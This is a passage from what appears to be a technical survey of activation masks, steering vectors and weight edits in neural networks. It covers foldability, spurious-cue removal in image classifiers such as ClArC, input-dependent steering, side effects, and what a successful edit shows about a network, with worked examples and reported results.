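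(He calls the estimate a lower bound, but this is certain only if every neuron contributes positively. With contributions of 4 and −1 and shares of 0.5 and 1, the estimate is 3, while the logit actually reaches zero at α = 2.)

A prediction depends on the gaps between logits, so a logit of zero has no special meaning for it. Flovik therefore compared α_crit with the mask strength at which accuracy on a class fell to 50%. The two were close in ResNet-18. In the vision transformer, a competing class overtook the correct one and changed the prediction well before the correct logit reached zero. The 50% point is more useful for deciding how strong a mask must be, but α_crit gives a value for each image.

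How well these masks worked also depended on the batch size Flovik used to train the classifier, even with the same architecture and training data. When he fine-tuned ResNet-18 on batches of 8 to 16 images, he could suppress every class almost completely at a moderate strength. With batches of 64 to 128, he could fully suppress only some classes, and in a few cases accuracy fell and then partly recovered as α rose. He suggests that large batches lead to more entangled features, but he did not test this.

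### Shifts that adapt to the input

Unlike a steering vector, a multiplier shifts an activation by an amount that varies with the input, (m − 1)z, and it still folds into the weights. Zhu and Khalili ask how far this can go. They train a score f that measures how strongly the activations express a concept, and then move the activations in the direction that raises the score fastest:

z̄ = z + α∇f(z)

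If f is linear, its gradient is constant and the edit is an ordinary steering vector. If f is quadratic, f(z) = zᵀAz + w · z + b with A symmetric, the edit becomes

z̄ = (I + 2αA)z + αw

This edit is a matrix times z plus a constant, so it folds into the next layer. When A is diagonal, the edit is exactly a mask, with multipliers 1 + 2αaⱼ and constants αwⱼ. Zhu and Khalili prove that, among smooth scores, only those of degree two or lower give an edit that folds. For example, for one neuron with f(z) = z³, the edit is z + 3αz², and no fixed weight can reproduce the square. The result covers edits that follow a gradient, but some other edits also fold, such as the quarter turn in the previous section, which is a matrix but not the gradient of any score.

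They tested a quadratic score on Llama-2-7B with the TruthfulQA questions. Its matrix A mixes neurons, so the edit can be folded into the weights but is not a mask. They also applied the average shift to every input as a fixed vector, to test whether it mattered that the shift varies between inputs. "True and informative" is the percentage of true answers times the percentage of informative ones. The last column shows how often the model ranked the one true answer first.

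| Edit | True and informative | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| quadratic, shift varies with the input | 20.43% | 35.37% |
| the same shift, averaged | 13.47% | 33.66% |
| vector from a linear score | 13.28% | 33.78% |
| difference of means | 18.82% | 33.78% |

Averaging the shift removed the quadratic method's advantage, which is good evidence that the advantage came from variation in the shift. In practice, a plain difference of means did nearly as well. It came within 1.6 percentage points on the first measure, and the gap on the second is about the size of the reported variation between runs. The quadratic edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, with a cross-entropy of 2.41 compared with 2.17 for the difference of means.

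Steer2Edit, the method of Sun and colleagues, also turns a fixed steering vector into shifts that vary with the input. It edits separate components of a language model, each of which is either one attention head's output matrix or the outgoing weights of one neuron in a fully connected block. Each component with weights W receives the rank-one update

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

Here v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1, and k̂ is the direction of Wᵀv. For an input h, the update shifts the component's output along v̂ by λ(k̂ · h), so the shift is largest for inputs that already produce a large output along v̂.

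The strength λ depends on g, the cosine between the steering vector and the component's output for its average input. A component is edited only if |g| exceeds a threshold, and the size of λ is proportional to the excess. With a threshold of 0.1 and a slope of 2.5, a component with g = 0.3 gets λ = 0.5, and one with g = 0.05 is not edited. λ is negative for components whose output usually points against the steering vector.

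For a single neuron, Steer2Edit adds a multiple of the steering vector to the neuron's outgoing weights. A mask can only scale or reverse those weights, so the two methods agree only if the weights are already parallel to the steering vector.

Sun and colleagues report that Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering method by 17.2% on resisting harmful requests, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning, when both methods performed equally well on unrelated tasks. One steering method, CAA, reached a similar trade-off on safety in Mistral-7B but did much worse on the other goals. The edits for safety and truthfulness fell mostly on a few attention heads, while those for shorter reasoning were spread over neurons in many layers.

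Steer2Edit differs from the steering methods in that it selects which components to change and varies the shift with each component's input. Applying the same shifts to the activations at run time would produce identical outputs, so Steer2Edit's gains do not show that editing weights is better than editing activations.

### From weight changes to activation shifts

Converting a weight update into a change of activations is usually inexact. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) derives steering vectors from trained weight updates. Each vector is the rate at which the hidden activations change as the update's strength rises from zero, averaged over many inputs. For one linear layer with weight update ΔW, the rate for input x is ΔW x, so the steering vector is ΔW x̄, where x̄ is the average input. The vector is exact for an average input and wrong to some extent for any other.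 Deep networks add a further error because their activations do not change linearly with the update's strength. The paper derives bounds on both errors.

The averaging can make an edit less accurate, as the rank-one edit of the produce classifier shows. Averaged over the nine items, this edit lowers the apple logit by 3.02 and raises the banana logit by 3.02. Applying these averages to every item as a fixed shift makes the classifier label two of the three apples and two of the three chilis as bananas. The original edit converted all three apples and no chilis, because it shifted the apples more.

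Kunda and colleagues report that their vectors controlled single and combined behaviours more accurately than existing steering methods. Weight updates are easier to combine than steering vectors, and some of that advantage apparently remains when the updates are converted into vectors.

Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, examine when a small shift can replace a small weight update. They analyse the gated block that most current language models use, which computes

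W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h)

where φ is an activation function. Shifting the input h has nearly the same kind of effect as changing W_g and W_u. Changing the last matrix, W_d, adds a term that does not appear when one shifts the block's input. A shift after the block can supply it. This is an equivalence "to first order", which means that it ignores effects that grow with the square of the change. Folding is exact for changes of any size, but it applies to far fewer of them.

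The shift must usually depend on h, because a weight update changes the output by different amounts for different inputs, and a fixed vector can match it for only one input or for the average. Adila and colleagues therefore train small linear functions of the activations instead of fixed vectors. They apply these functions after the skip connection is added back, where a shift can also make up for changes in the attention block. On average across tasks and models, this came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters.

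Editing weights and editing activations can still differ, even with an adaptive shift. Suppose a block receives x and returns x + F(x), and each edit can only rescale what it acts on. Changing the block's output weights gives x + aF(x), which leaves the skipped x unchanged. Scaling the activations after the block gives b(x + F(x)), which scales both parts equally. Using both edits gives bx + abF(x), which allows any pair of strengths as long as b is not zero. Adila and colleagues found that training both kinds of edit together could improve accuracy by up to 3.8% over either one alone, but only after they forced the two to learn different things.

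### Removing a concept from activations or from weights

*Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (Fraser and Wielopolski, 2025) compares an activation edit with a weight edit on a single concept. The networks compress a colour into a vector of four or five numbers, scale the vector to length 1, and reconstruct the colour from it. During training, a few labelled examples pull "red" towards the positive end of the first number. Some networks are also trained with a penalty that pushes this number towards zero for all other colours.

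One edit to remove red suppressed the red component of the activations at run time, and the other set the weights into and out of the first number to zero. The table shows how much each edit raised the reconstruction error.

| Colour | No penalty: suppression | No penalty: zeroed weights | With penalty: suppression | With penalty: zeroed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | +0.28 | +0.33 | +0.21 | +0.34 |
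| cyan | 0.00 | +0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the penalty, zeroing the weights destroyed cyan as thoroughly as red. Cyan is the opposite of red, and the network had evidently represented it with negative values of the same number. Suppression spared cyan because, according to the detailed formula in the paper's appendix, it acts only on positive values. The simpler formula in the main text would have removed the negative values too. A fixed binary mask that deleted the number for every input would also have damaged cyan, so the difference comes from the sign condition, not from editing activations instead of weights.

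Zeroing the weights also takes effect before the network rescales the numbers to length 1, whereas a mask can be applied afterward. If cyan had the values (−0.98, 0.2), zeroing the first would leave (0, 0.2), which the rescaling would stretch to (0, 1). A binary mask after the rescaling would pass on (0, 0.2). This mask can be folded into the weights that take the masked number as input, but not into the weights that produce it, because the rescaling in between is nonlinear.

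The table shows figures from the most selective of the best networks in each set of 60 training runs. Across all the runs, suppression was reliably selective in networks without the penalty, while the selectivity of zeroing the weights varied much more between runs, even in networks with the penalty.

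## Side effects and masks that depend on the input

A fixed mask acts on every input, including the many that need no correction. If only one class relies on a masked neuron, the damage is limited to that class. But several classes often rely on the same neuron, so a mask that corrects one class can cause errors in another.

### One neuron, two classes

A classifier can learn to treat hurdles as evidence for "horse" if many of its training photographs show horses jumping over them. *Reactive Model Correction* (Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to explain how a correction can do harm. Hurdles are often striped, so suppressing the network's response to them can also suppress its response to stripes, which it needs to tell zebras from horses.

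Suppose a classifier has three hidden neurons. Neuron h responds to horse-like bodies, c to cow-like bodies and s to stripes. The logits are:

- horse: 2h + s
- cow: 3c
- zebra: 4h + 2s − 7

| Photograph | (h, c, s) | No mask | s deleted | s deleted only if the first answer is "horse" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse in a field | (2, 0, 0) | horse | horse | horse |
| horse at a hurdle | (2, 0, 2) | horse | horse | horse |
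| cow in a field | (1, 1, 0) | cow | cow | cow |
| cow at a hurdle | (1, 1, 4) | **horse** | cow | cow |
| zebra | (2, 0, 4) | zebra | **horse** | zebra |

Deleting s corrects the cow at the hurdle and breaks the zebra. No other multiplier or constant for s would do better, because both photographs have s = 4. The cow needs a masked value below 1, and the zebra needs one above 3. (Tripling c would make all five answers right, but the classifier would still count hurdles as evidence for "horse".)

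The last column applies the same deletion, but only to inputs that the unmasked network classifies as horses. The network doesn't classify the zebra as a horse, so its stripe activations remain.

### Removing misleading cues from image classifiers

ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs, has a real cue of this kind. Coloured band-aids appear only beside one sort of benign mole, so a network can learn that a band-aid means "benign" and miss a cancer. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) introduces Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) to remove such cues. A linear classifier is trained to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it, all from one class. Its weight vector, scaled to length 1, is the artefact's direction v.

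One of ClArC's two versions, the augmentative one, adds the artefact to images of other classes so that it no longer separates the classes, and then retrains the network. The simplest form adds v, so it is an additive mask. Blending a watermark into a photograph is also a mask, with one multiplier and one constant per pixel. In both cases the mask only prepares the training data, and the retraining corrects the network.

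The projective version, P-ClArC, needs no retraining. It replaces the activations with

z̄ = z − (v · (z − z₀)) v

where z₀ is the average for images without the artefact. This sets the component along v to its usual clean value and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. Like other projections, P-ClArC is not a mask unless v points along a single neuron, but it still folds into the next layer.

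The method assumes that clean images do not vary along v. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and z₀ = (1, 1). If an image with the artefact has activations (4, 5), the method moves them to (1, 1), as intended. But it also moves a clean image's activations from (2, 1) to (1.64, 0.52), although they needed no correction.

Anders and colleagues tested P-ClArC on ISIC 2019 by adding the band-aid direction to the activations of every image. In a late layer, this cut the average probability of the true class from 0.97 to 0.11, and P-ClArC reversed nearly all of the drop. The test is partly circular, because the method removes the same vector that the test adds. Anders and colleagues also used heatmaps to check that the vector responded to band-aids.

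A classifier that predicted gender from faces was harder to correct. It relied on shirt collars as a sign of "male", and the collar direction also included visible ears. The share of wrong predictions that P-ClArC corrected was larger than the share of right predictions it made wrong. But the network had been right 94% of the time, so P-ClArC introduced more errors than it fixed. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that P-ClArC reduced accuracy on clean images to "unacceptable levels".

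### Correcting only the affected images

Bareeva and colleagues kept the projection but applied it only under certain conditions. In their reactive version, R-ClArC, the condition can be that the network first predicts a class associated with the artefact, that a linear detector finds the artefact in the activations, or both. They tested it on three networks with three artefacts from ISIC 2019: band-aids, skin markers and light reflections. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on test images with a pasted reflection.

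| When the correction applies | Clean: ResNet18 | Clean: VGG16 | Clean: EfficientNet-B0 | Reflection: ResNet18 | Reflection: VGG16 | Reflection: EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 83.3% | 79.5% | 85.3% | 50.1% | 20.1% | 57.9% |
| always (P-ClArC) | 61.0% | 63.8% | 51.5% | 45.1% | 56.8% | 51.7% |
| class predicted | 83.3% | 78.2% | 78.6% | 59.5% | 47.7% | 65.7% |
| artefact detected | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 46.2% | 27.6% | 59.8% |
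| both | 83.0% | 79.2% | 84.4% | 50.3% | 27.4% | 63.0% |

Applied to every image, the correction cost 16 to 34 percentage points of clean accuracy. With both conditions, it cost less than one point.

Results on affected images are mixed. Bareeva and colleagues write that R-ClArC consistently beat the unedited networks on these images, but on ResNet18 the detector-only version did worse than no correction. On VGG16, constant correction raised accuracy from 20.1% to 56.8%, while the two versions with a detector reached only about 27%, probably because the detector missed reflections. The VGG16 reflection detector was 93.4% accurate on held-out images, but those contained natural reflections, not pasted ones. If it had caught 93% of the pasted reflections, accuracy should have come close to 56.8%. The small improvement suggests that it caught only a minority.

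The clearest success was on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated images. Bareeva and colleagues put a green box into a third of one class's training images and gave those images the other class's label, so the networks learned to associate the box with class 1. The unedited ResNet18 classified 98.8% of clean images and 12.1% of images with the box correctly. Constant correction raised accuracy on images with the box to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean images to 40.1%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The direction for the box overlapped with the features of class 1, so removing it also removed part of those features. With the detector, accuracy was 97.6% on clean images and 97.0% on images with the box. The class condition alone left clean accuracy at 40.1%, because every class 1 bird that the network classified correctly also met the condition.

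On the other two networks, the projection removed none of the box's effect. The version with both conditions scored exactly the same as the unedited network, both on clean images and on images with the box, so it apparently preserved clean accuracy by changing almost nothing.

Making a correction depend on the input cannot fix it if it misses its target. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares projection with retraining on altered images. For a hair-colour classifier, projection scored 22.6 on the paper's measure of improvement and retraining 70.6. The paper's explanation is that a large vision model spreads a concept over redundant directions, so removing one leaves the rest. A binary mask has the same problem if it removes a neuron but leaves its duplicates.

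### A detector, a threshold and a mask

The same approach works with any mask μ. In outline:

1. Run the feature extractor to get the activations z.
2. Compute a detector score from z, such as a weighted sum of the activations.
3. Set r = 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and r = 0 otherwise.
4. Pass (1 − r)z + rμ(z) to the classifier part.

A class condition takes an extra step, because the classifier part has to run once without the mask to produce a first answer.

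In the animal example, no linear detector can single out the hurdle photograph. The activations of the horse at a hurdle, (2, 0, 2), lie halfway between those of the horse in a field and those of the zebra, so any weighted sum that is above a threshold for the hurdle photograph is also above it for at least one of the other two.

The strength r can also vary smoothly between 0 and 1. In *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) do this for language models, with a separate strength for every token. To reduce toxicity, they take toxic texts and neutral "control" texts, average each text's activations over its tokens, and train a logistic regression at each layer to tell the two groups apart. Its output, the estimated probability that the activations come from a toxic text, is r. Stoehr and colleagues also compute their input-dependent scalars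 from the activations.

If the underlying edit multiplies an activation by ω and adds β, weighting the edit by r gives a mask with multiplier 1 − r + rω and constant rβ. For example, with ω = 0.2 and β = 0, a token that looks toxic (r = 0.9) gets a multiplier of 0.28, while a neutral one (r = 0.05) gets 0.96.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report that steering methods gave a better trade-off between toxicity and general ability when their strength varied with the input than when it was fixed. Variable strength also beat three other conditional methods, including CAST, which uses a threshold. One version trains the mask and the detector together, which works only with a penalty for changing the control texts. Without the penalty, training pushed r close to 1 for every input, so the edit was effectively fixed again.

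The main drawback of an input-dependent mask is that the detector makes errors. At a layer that represents the concept poorly, r tends to stay near 0.5, so every input gets about half the edit. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues suggest that cautious users skip such layers.

When the artefact is rare, a threshold detector can flag more clean images than affected ones. The detectors of Bareeva and colleagues were between 88.6% and 100% accurate on held-out data. Suppose a detector is wrong 5% of the time in both directions, and 100 of 10,000 images contain the artefact. It flags 95 of those 100, but also 495 of the 9,900 clean images, so about five out of six corrections are made to images that don't need them. This is still far better than a fixed edit, which would change all 9,900 clean images.

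A mask that depends on the input also cannot be folded into the weights, so the detector has to run with the network. The extra computation is small, about two operations per activation in dynamically scaled steering.

### Choosing the edit that disturbs least

One can also choose a less disruptive edit instead of restricting when an edit applies. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) observe in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* that many different activation vectors express a target concept equally strongly. Their method, COAST, picks the one that disturbs other concepts least.

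They scale the activations z to length 1 and require the edited vector z̄ to have length 1 and a chosen alignment α with the target direction d, so that d · z̄ = α. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along the other concept directions f:

average of (f · (z̄ − z))² = (z̄ − z)ᵀ Σ (z̄ − z)

The matrix Σ records how much it costs to move in each direction.

Suppose z = (0, 1, 0), d = (1, 0, 0) and α = 0.6. The shortest move leads to (0.6, 0.8, 0). If another concept lies along (1, 0, 1)/√2, its value rises from 0 to 0.42 as a side effect. The vector (0.6, 0.53, −0.6) has the same alignment with the target and leaves the other concept at 0. But it lowers the second activation from 1 to 0.53 instead of 0.8, which may cause other side effects.

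Σ determines the balance in such trade-offs. Nobody can list all the concepts in a language model, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ from the model's activations on ordinary text. This amounts to assuming that disturbing the directions in which activations are usually large does the most harm.

In tests on the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, accuracy on six benchmarks was lower when collateral damage was higher, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Stronger steering would tend to increase damage and reduce accuracy together, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that Σ identifies the right directions. The comparison with other methods is better evidence, because COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than adding a vector did at the same rate of successful steering. COAST added 0.9% to 4% overhead to running the model.

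COAST mixes neurons and applies a shift that depends on z, so it is not a mask. It also does not determine whether an input needs editing. A detector could do that, and Nguyen and colleagues describe their work as complementary to conditional steering.

### Suppressing a concept in one part of an image

An edit can also depend on position. Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, suppress a concept only where it appears in the image. They train one sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations for small image patches and another on CLIP's summary of the whole image. A learned matrix links the local concepts to the global ones, and a linear classifier predicts the class from the global ones.

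Multiplying a local concept's value at each patch by 1 + δM suppresses the concept within a chosen region. M is 1 inside the region and 0 outside, and δ runs from 0 (no change) to −1 (complete removal). For a fixed region, this is a real-valued mask on the autoencoder's units, but the region, and so the mask, differs from image to image. In the experiment, the regions came from human-drawn outlines of object parts in the Part-ImageNet data set, so no detector was needed.

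The probability of the predicted class fell steadily as suppression increased. The snake's body was one of the three parts with the largest effects. Removing the "snake body" concept there lowered the probability by 16.7 percentage points on average and by more than 30 in the most extreme case. Suppressing the same concept outside the outlined region had a much smaller effect.

As a further control, Benou and Riklin Raviv suppressed ten randomly chosen local concepts for each image and part, and found virtually no effect on average. This control is weaker than it sounds because the autoencoder has 8,192 local concepts and activates only about 12 of them at any patch. A randomly chosen concept is therefore almost always zero there already, so suppressing it changes nothing. Choosing randomly among the concepts active in the region would be a much better test of whether the effect is specific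 to the deliberately chosen concept. The result outside the region is better evidence, though it tests where a concept is suppressed more than which concept is suppressed.

### Measuring the side effects

The snake experiment tracked the probability of only one class, which is enough to measure the intended effect but misses side effects in other classes. Overall accuracy can also hide side effects, as the EfficientNet-B0 results on ISIC 2019 illustrate. After constant correction, the network still classified 51.5% of clean images correctly, but its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. If F1 is averaged equally over the eight classes, 8.5% is exactly the score of a classifier that gives the same answer every time and is right on 51.5% of images. Only the largest class, benign moles, could make up more than half of the images, so the corrected network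 was evidently labeling everything a benign mole and no longer detecting cancer.

Masking can change a classifier's confidence without changing its prediction. In the animal example, deleting s leaves the horse at a hurdle classified as a horse but raises the probability of "horse" from 73% to 94%. The zebra is more worrying, because the original classifier is right with 73% confidence and the masked one is wrong with 94% confidence. Anyone who relies on low confidence to catch errors would miss this mistake.

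Test data also need to break the link between the cue and the class. Otherwise, a network that relies on the cue scores well, and removing the cue appears to harm it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a network to judge whether a small square was dark or bright, with a background whose brightness matched the right answer in 98% of images. The network scored 97.5% on validation images with the same link, but 51.1% on a balanced test set and 1.8% on the worst of the four combinations of square and background.

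P-ClArC followed by further training raised those last two figures to 78.6% and 37.3%. On all nine data sets that Delzer and Bender tried, it improved both the average over groups and the result for the worst group. These results were more favourable to P-ClArC than the tests without retraining, probably because the later layers could adapt to the projected activations.

Each group also needs enough validation images. For most of the data sets, Delzer and Bender kept only two in each minority group, to imitate the shortage of data in medicine. A single image then changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points, which makes it very hard to choose a good layer or strength for the correction.

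## What a successful mask shows about the network

It is tempting to treat a mask that works as an explanation of the network. The argument has three steps:

1. Masking these neurons changes the prediction as planned.
2. The change is specific, so the other predictions stay the same.
3. Therefore the network normally uses these neurons for that decision.

The first two statements describe the masked network, and the third describes the original one. Inferring the third from the first two requires more evidence than a changed prediction.

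### Perfect control without an explanation

If we record the 8,192 activations from any photograph that VGG16 classifies as a bald eagle, and pass that fixed vector to the classifier part whatever the input, every prediction becomes "bald eagle". This is a mask with multipliers of zero and the recorded values as constants. But it shows only that this one vector leads to "bald eagle", which we already knew from the photograph.

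An edit can be perfectly specific and still reveal nothing about how VGG16 tells two classes apart. Suppose we want to turn airliner predictions into warplane predictions. We could run the unmasked network first and, whenever it predicts "airliner", substitute activations recorded from a warplane image. This changes every airliner prediction and no others, so both premises hold, but we never had to know which activations matter.

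Both edits overwrite the whole layer. A fixed mask on a few neurons is more informative because it can change the output only through the effects those neurons already have on later layers. Its constants should also be small, because setting a neuron's activation to 10,000 could force the "warplane" class even if the neuron has a tiny weight into that logit and normally has almost no influence on it.

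### Random neurons as a control

A small edit can succeed in many places in a network. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) starts from an existing method for making the language model Alpaca-7B more truthful. The method selects the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads from which a linear classifier best detects truthful answers, and adds a difference of means to their outputs. Editing these heads this way worked clearly better than editing 16 random ones.

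Wang and Veitch then trained the edit instead of using a difference of means. At the selected heads, it worked about as well as training the output matrices of all the attention layers. But it often worked just as well at the same random heads as before. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time, and at five of them the edit matched the full training. The linear classifier could not detect truthfulness well from any of those five.

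The edits were less local than they sound. The vector was added only to the chosen heads, but its strength could depend on the activations of every head in the layer, so an edit at one head could use information from the other 31. Still, several locations worked equally well, which undermines inferring a location from a successful edit.

A random control for a mask should use as many neurons as the mask and get the same tuning effort. If someone trains the multipliers and constants for the chosen neurons, they should also train them for the random ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) adds that a successful edit does not by itself show that editing that component was necessary for the behaviour or the best option.

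The classes that the mask is not meant to change are a second control. If deleting a neuron hurts performance on every class, the neuron matters to the network but has no special role in the decision under study.

### Necessity and sufficiency

"The network uses these neurons" can mean that the prediction needs them or that they are enough to produce it. Suppose two neurons each add 2 to the "cat" logit, and the only other class has a fixed logit.

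| Rival's logit | Both neurons on | One deleted | Both deleted | Each neuron is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | cat | rival | sufficient but not necessary |
| 3 | cat | rival | rival | necessary but not sufficient |

Deleting a group of neurons tests whether they are necessary, and deleting all the others tests whether they are sufficient. When Hada and colleagues kept only the 1,366 activations in their mimic tree, VGG16's predictions barely changed, so those neurons are sufficient as a group. They may not be necessary, because the other 6,826 might also be enough. Hada and colleagues do not report the reverse test, deleting the 1,366 and keeping the rest. Bau and colleagues ran both tests for the ski resort class and found that the 20 most important units came close to being both necessary and sufficient.

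The "none to class k" masks add constants to the neurons they keep, so they are not a clean test of whether the removed neurons are necessary for predicting class k. Class k might disappear from the predictions because the mask removed the evidence for it or because the constants strengthened other classes. Running the same mask without the constants would distinguish these two explanations.

The "all to class k" masks show that switching certain neurons on can cause a prediction. Hada and colleagues compare this with experiments on mice, in which researchers removed all visual input and stimulated about 20 neurons in the visual cortex. This triggered the same behaviours as the neurons' normal activity. In both cases the neurons can produce the result, but other neurons may also contribute when the input is natural.

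### Activations the network never produces

One objection is that a mask may work by creating activations that no input would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a small example. Four activations feed three ReLU neurons:

- p = ReLU(0.75z₁ + 0.25z₂ + 0.5z₄ − 0.5)
- q = ReLU(z₂ − 0.5)
- r = ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − z₄)

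The network answers "A" if p + q + r is above zero and "B" otherwise. Each class has two natural inputs, and the difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This vector is an additive mask meant to turn B into A.

| Activations | p | q | r | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| second A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| first B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
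| second B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| first B, masked: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| second B, masked: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The mask works on both inputs, but neither success shows how the network recognises A. On the first input, the mask works only through r, which is zero for every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. The second input reaches "A" through p, as the first natural A does, but only because z₄ is still 0.5. Among the natural inputs, z₄ is positive only in class B.

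A hidden pathway can also have delayed effects. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a context signal that favours it. The masked first B switches to C once the signal exceeds 0.75, but no natural input switches until the signal exceeds 1.25. Someone who tested the mask only with weak signals would miss this difference.

Binary masks can also create unnatural activations. Zero is a normal value for a single ReLU neuron, but a particular combination of zeros may never occur on natural inputs. Grant and colleagues prove a similar result for swapping single activations between two natural inputs. If the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, a swap can produce a point 1.41 from the centre. Repeated swaps will eventually produce activations outside the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

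Some unnatural activations are harmless. A change has no effect on the prediction if the next layer's weights cancel it, which is why different additive masks for VGG16 can have the same effect. Hidden pathways are a bigger problem for explaining the network than for controlling it, where they matter only if they cause side effects.

Grant and colleagues recommend measuring how far the edited activations are from natural ones, testing the edit in different contexts, and checking for ReLU neurons that switch on only under the edit. They also suggest moving the edited activations to the nearest mixture of natural ones. In their example, this changes the activations for both masked inputs to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and the network classifies them as B again. They conclude that the original effect came from the unnatural activations. But (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) is also the average of the activations for the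 two natural A inputs, and the network does not classify it as A. A mixture of natural activations can itself be unnatural, so this check can reject a good edit.

Another option is to penalise unnatural activations while training the edit. In a test on a language model, a small penalty brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without reducing the edit's success rate.

### Changing a stored value or pushing towards an answer

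Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, describe what better evidence looks like. They trained the language model Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to follow a series of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state is a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves. They then changed the activations at the token where the model had just written this bit to match the opposite value, but left the written text the same.

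If the model computes from those activations, it should apply the next move to the edited state. Among cases where the original and edited states lead to different results, it did so 80% of the time under one set of rules for the moves and 91% under another. With equally large groups of random directions, the rate was about 2%.

Two further tests showed that the edit did not simply supply an answer. When Shih and colleagues kept the edit and changed the next move, the model's answer changed to match. They also copied in activations from a different sequence, whose next bit was the opposite of the one the current move required. The model's answer still matched the current move in 80% and 90% of cases. The main results held in a second model, Mistral-7B.

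Models that were not trained on the intermediate states failed these tests, even though a linear classifier could read the bit perfectly from the same token. A value can therefore be readable from the activations without the model using it.

Shih and colleagues then tried ordinary steering on the same task. The steering vector produced the intended next state in 64% of cases, compared with 80% for the direct edit. But at most 13.4% of the vector's squared length lay in the 16 directions that the direct edit used. The two edits had similar effects on the answers even though they changed the activations in mostly different directions.

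A second experiment tested whether steering recreates the activations a model produces when it performs a task normally. Qwen2.5-7B changed verbs from present to past tense, and Llama-3.1-8B translated English to Spanish. Each prompt had ten worked examples. In the shuffled version, the answers were swapped between examples, and the edits were meant to restore the correct behaviour.

The table shows how much each edit favoured the right answer over a wrong one. A score of 1 equals the gain from copying the correct prompt's activations into the last token at the chosen layer and every later layer.

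| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| correct activations, chosen layer only | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| steering vector at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| natural change, enlarged to the steering vector's length | 0.612 | −0.101 |
| steering vector for another task, same length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| random vector, same length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

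Copying the natural activations at one layer achieved less than 2% of the reference gain. The steering vectors worked, but they were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. When scaled to the natural size, they did almost nothing. Successful steering at these layers therefore worked by some means other than restoring the natural state.

The last three rows test whether the vector's direction mattered. In Llama, only the vector for the right task clearly helped. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked at least as well, so success there is weak evidence about what the vector represents.

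Shih and colleagues also added the vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. In all 14 cases they tested, the subtraction removed the task-specific effect unless it came late in the network. They found no sign that the model had quickly turned the vector into a lasting record of the task. When they reassigned the answer labels in the prompt, the unedited models usually followed the new labels but the steering effect did not, so the vector was not an abstract signal for "the correct answer".

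The comparison with natural activations has a weakness. The steering vectors average the outputs of attention heads in layer 13 or later, but Shih and colleagues applied them after blocks 7 and 8, where the last token may carry little information about the task. This would explain why the natural change was so small and why copying it had no effect. The reference edit was bound to work because it also replaced the output of the last layer. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant state could arise later or at other tokens. They also acknowledge that they tested only one task and, in each model, only one layer, which they chose because steering worked there.

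In VGG16, every path from the image to the prediction passes through the masked layer, so copying in all the activations of a real warplane will always produce "warplane", which makes that test uninformative. One could still usefully test size by shrinking a mask's constants until the activations stay within their natural range and checking whether the mask still works.

### Components that compensate

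The second objection is that deleting a component can make it look less important than it is, because other components make up for the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they replaced the output of one attention layer in a language model with seven billion parameters, a later attention layer contributed more to the predicted word. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so dropout doesn't explain this compensation.

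Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between words. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalization, which usually amplifies the remaining contributions when a head is removed.

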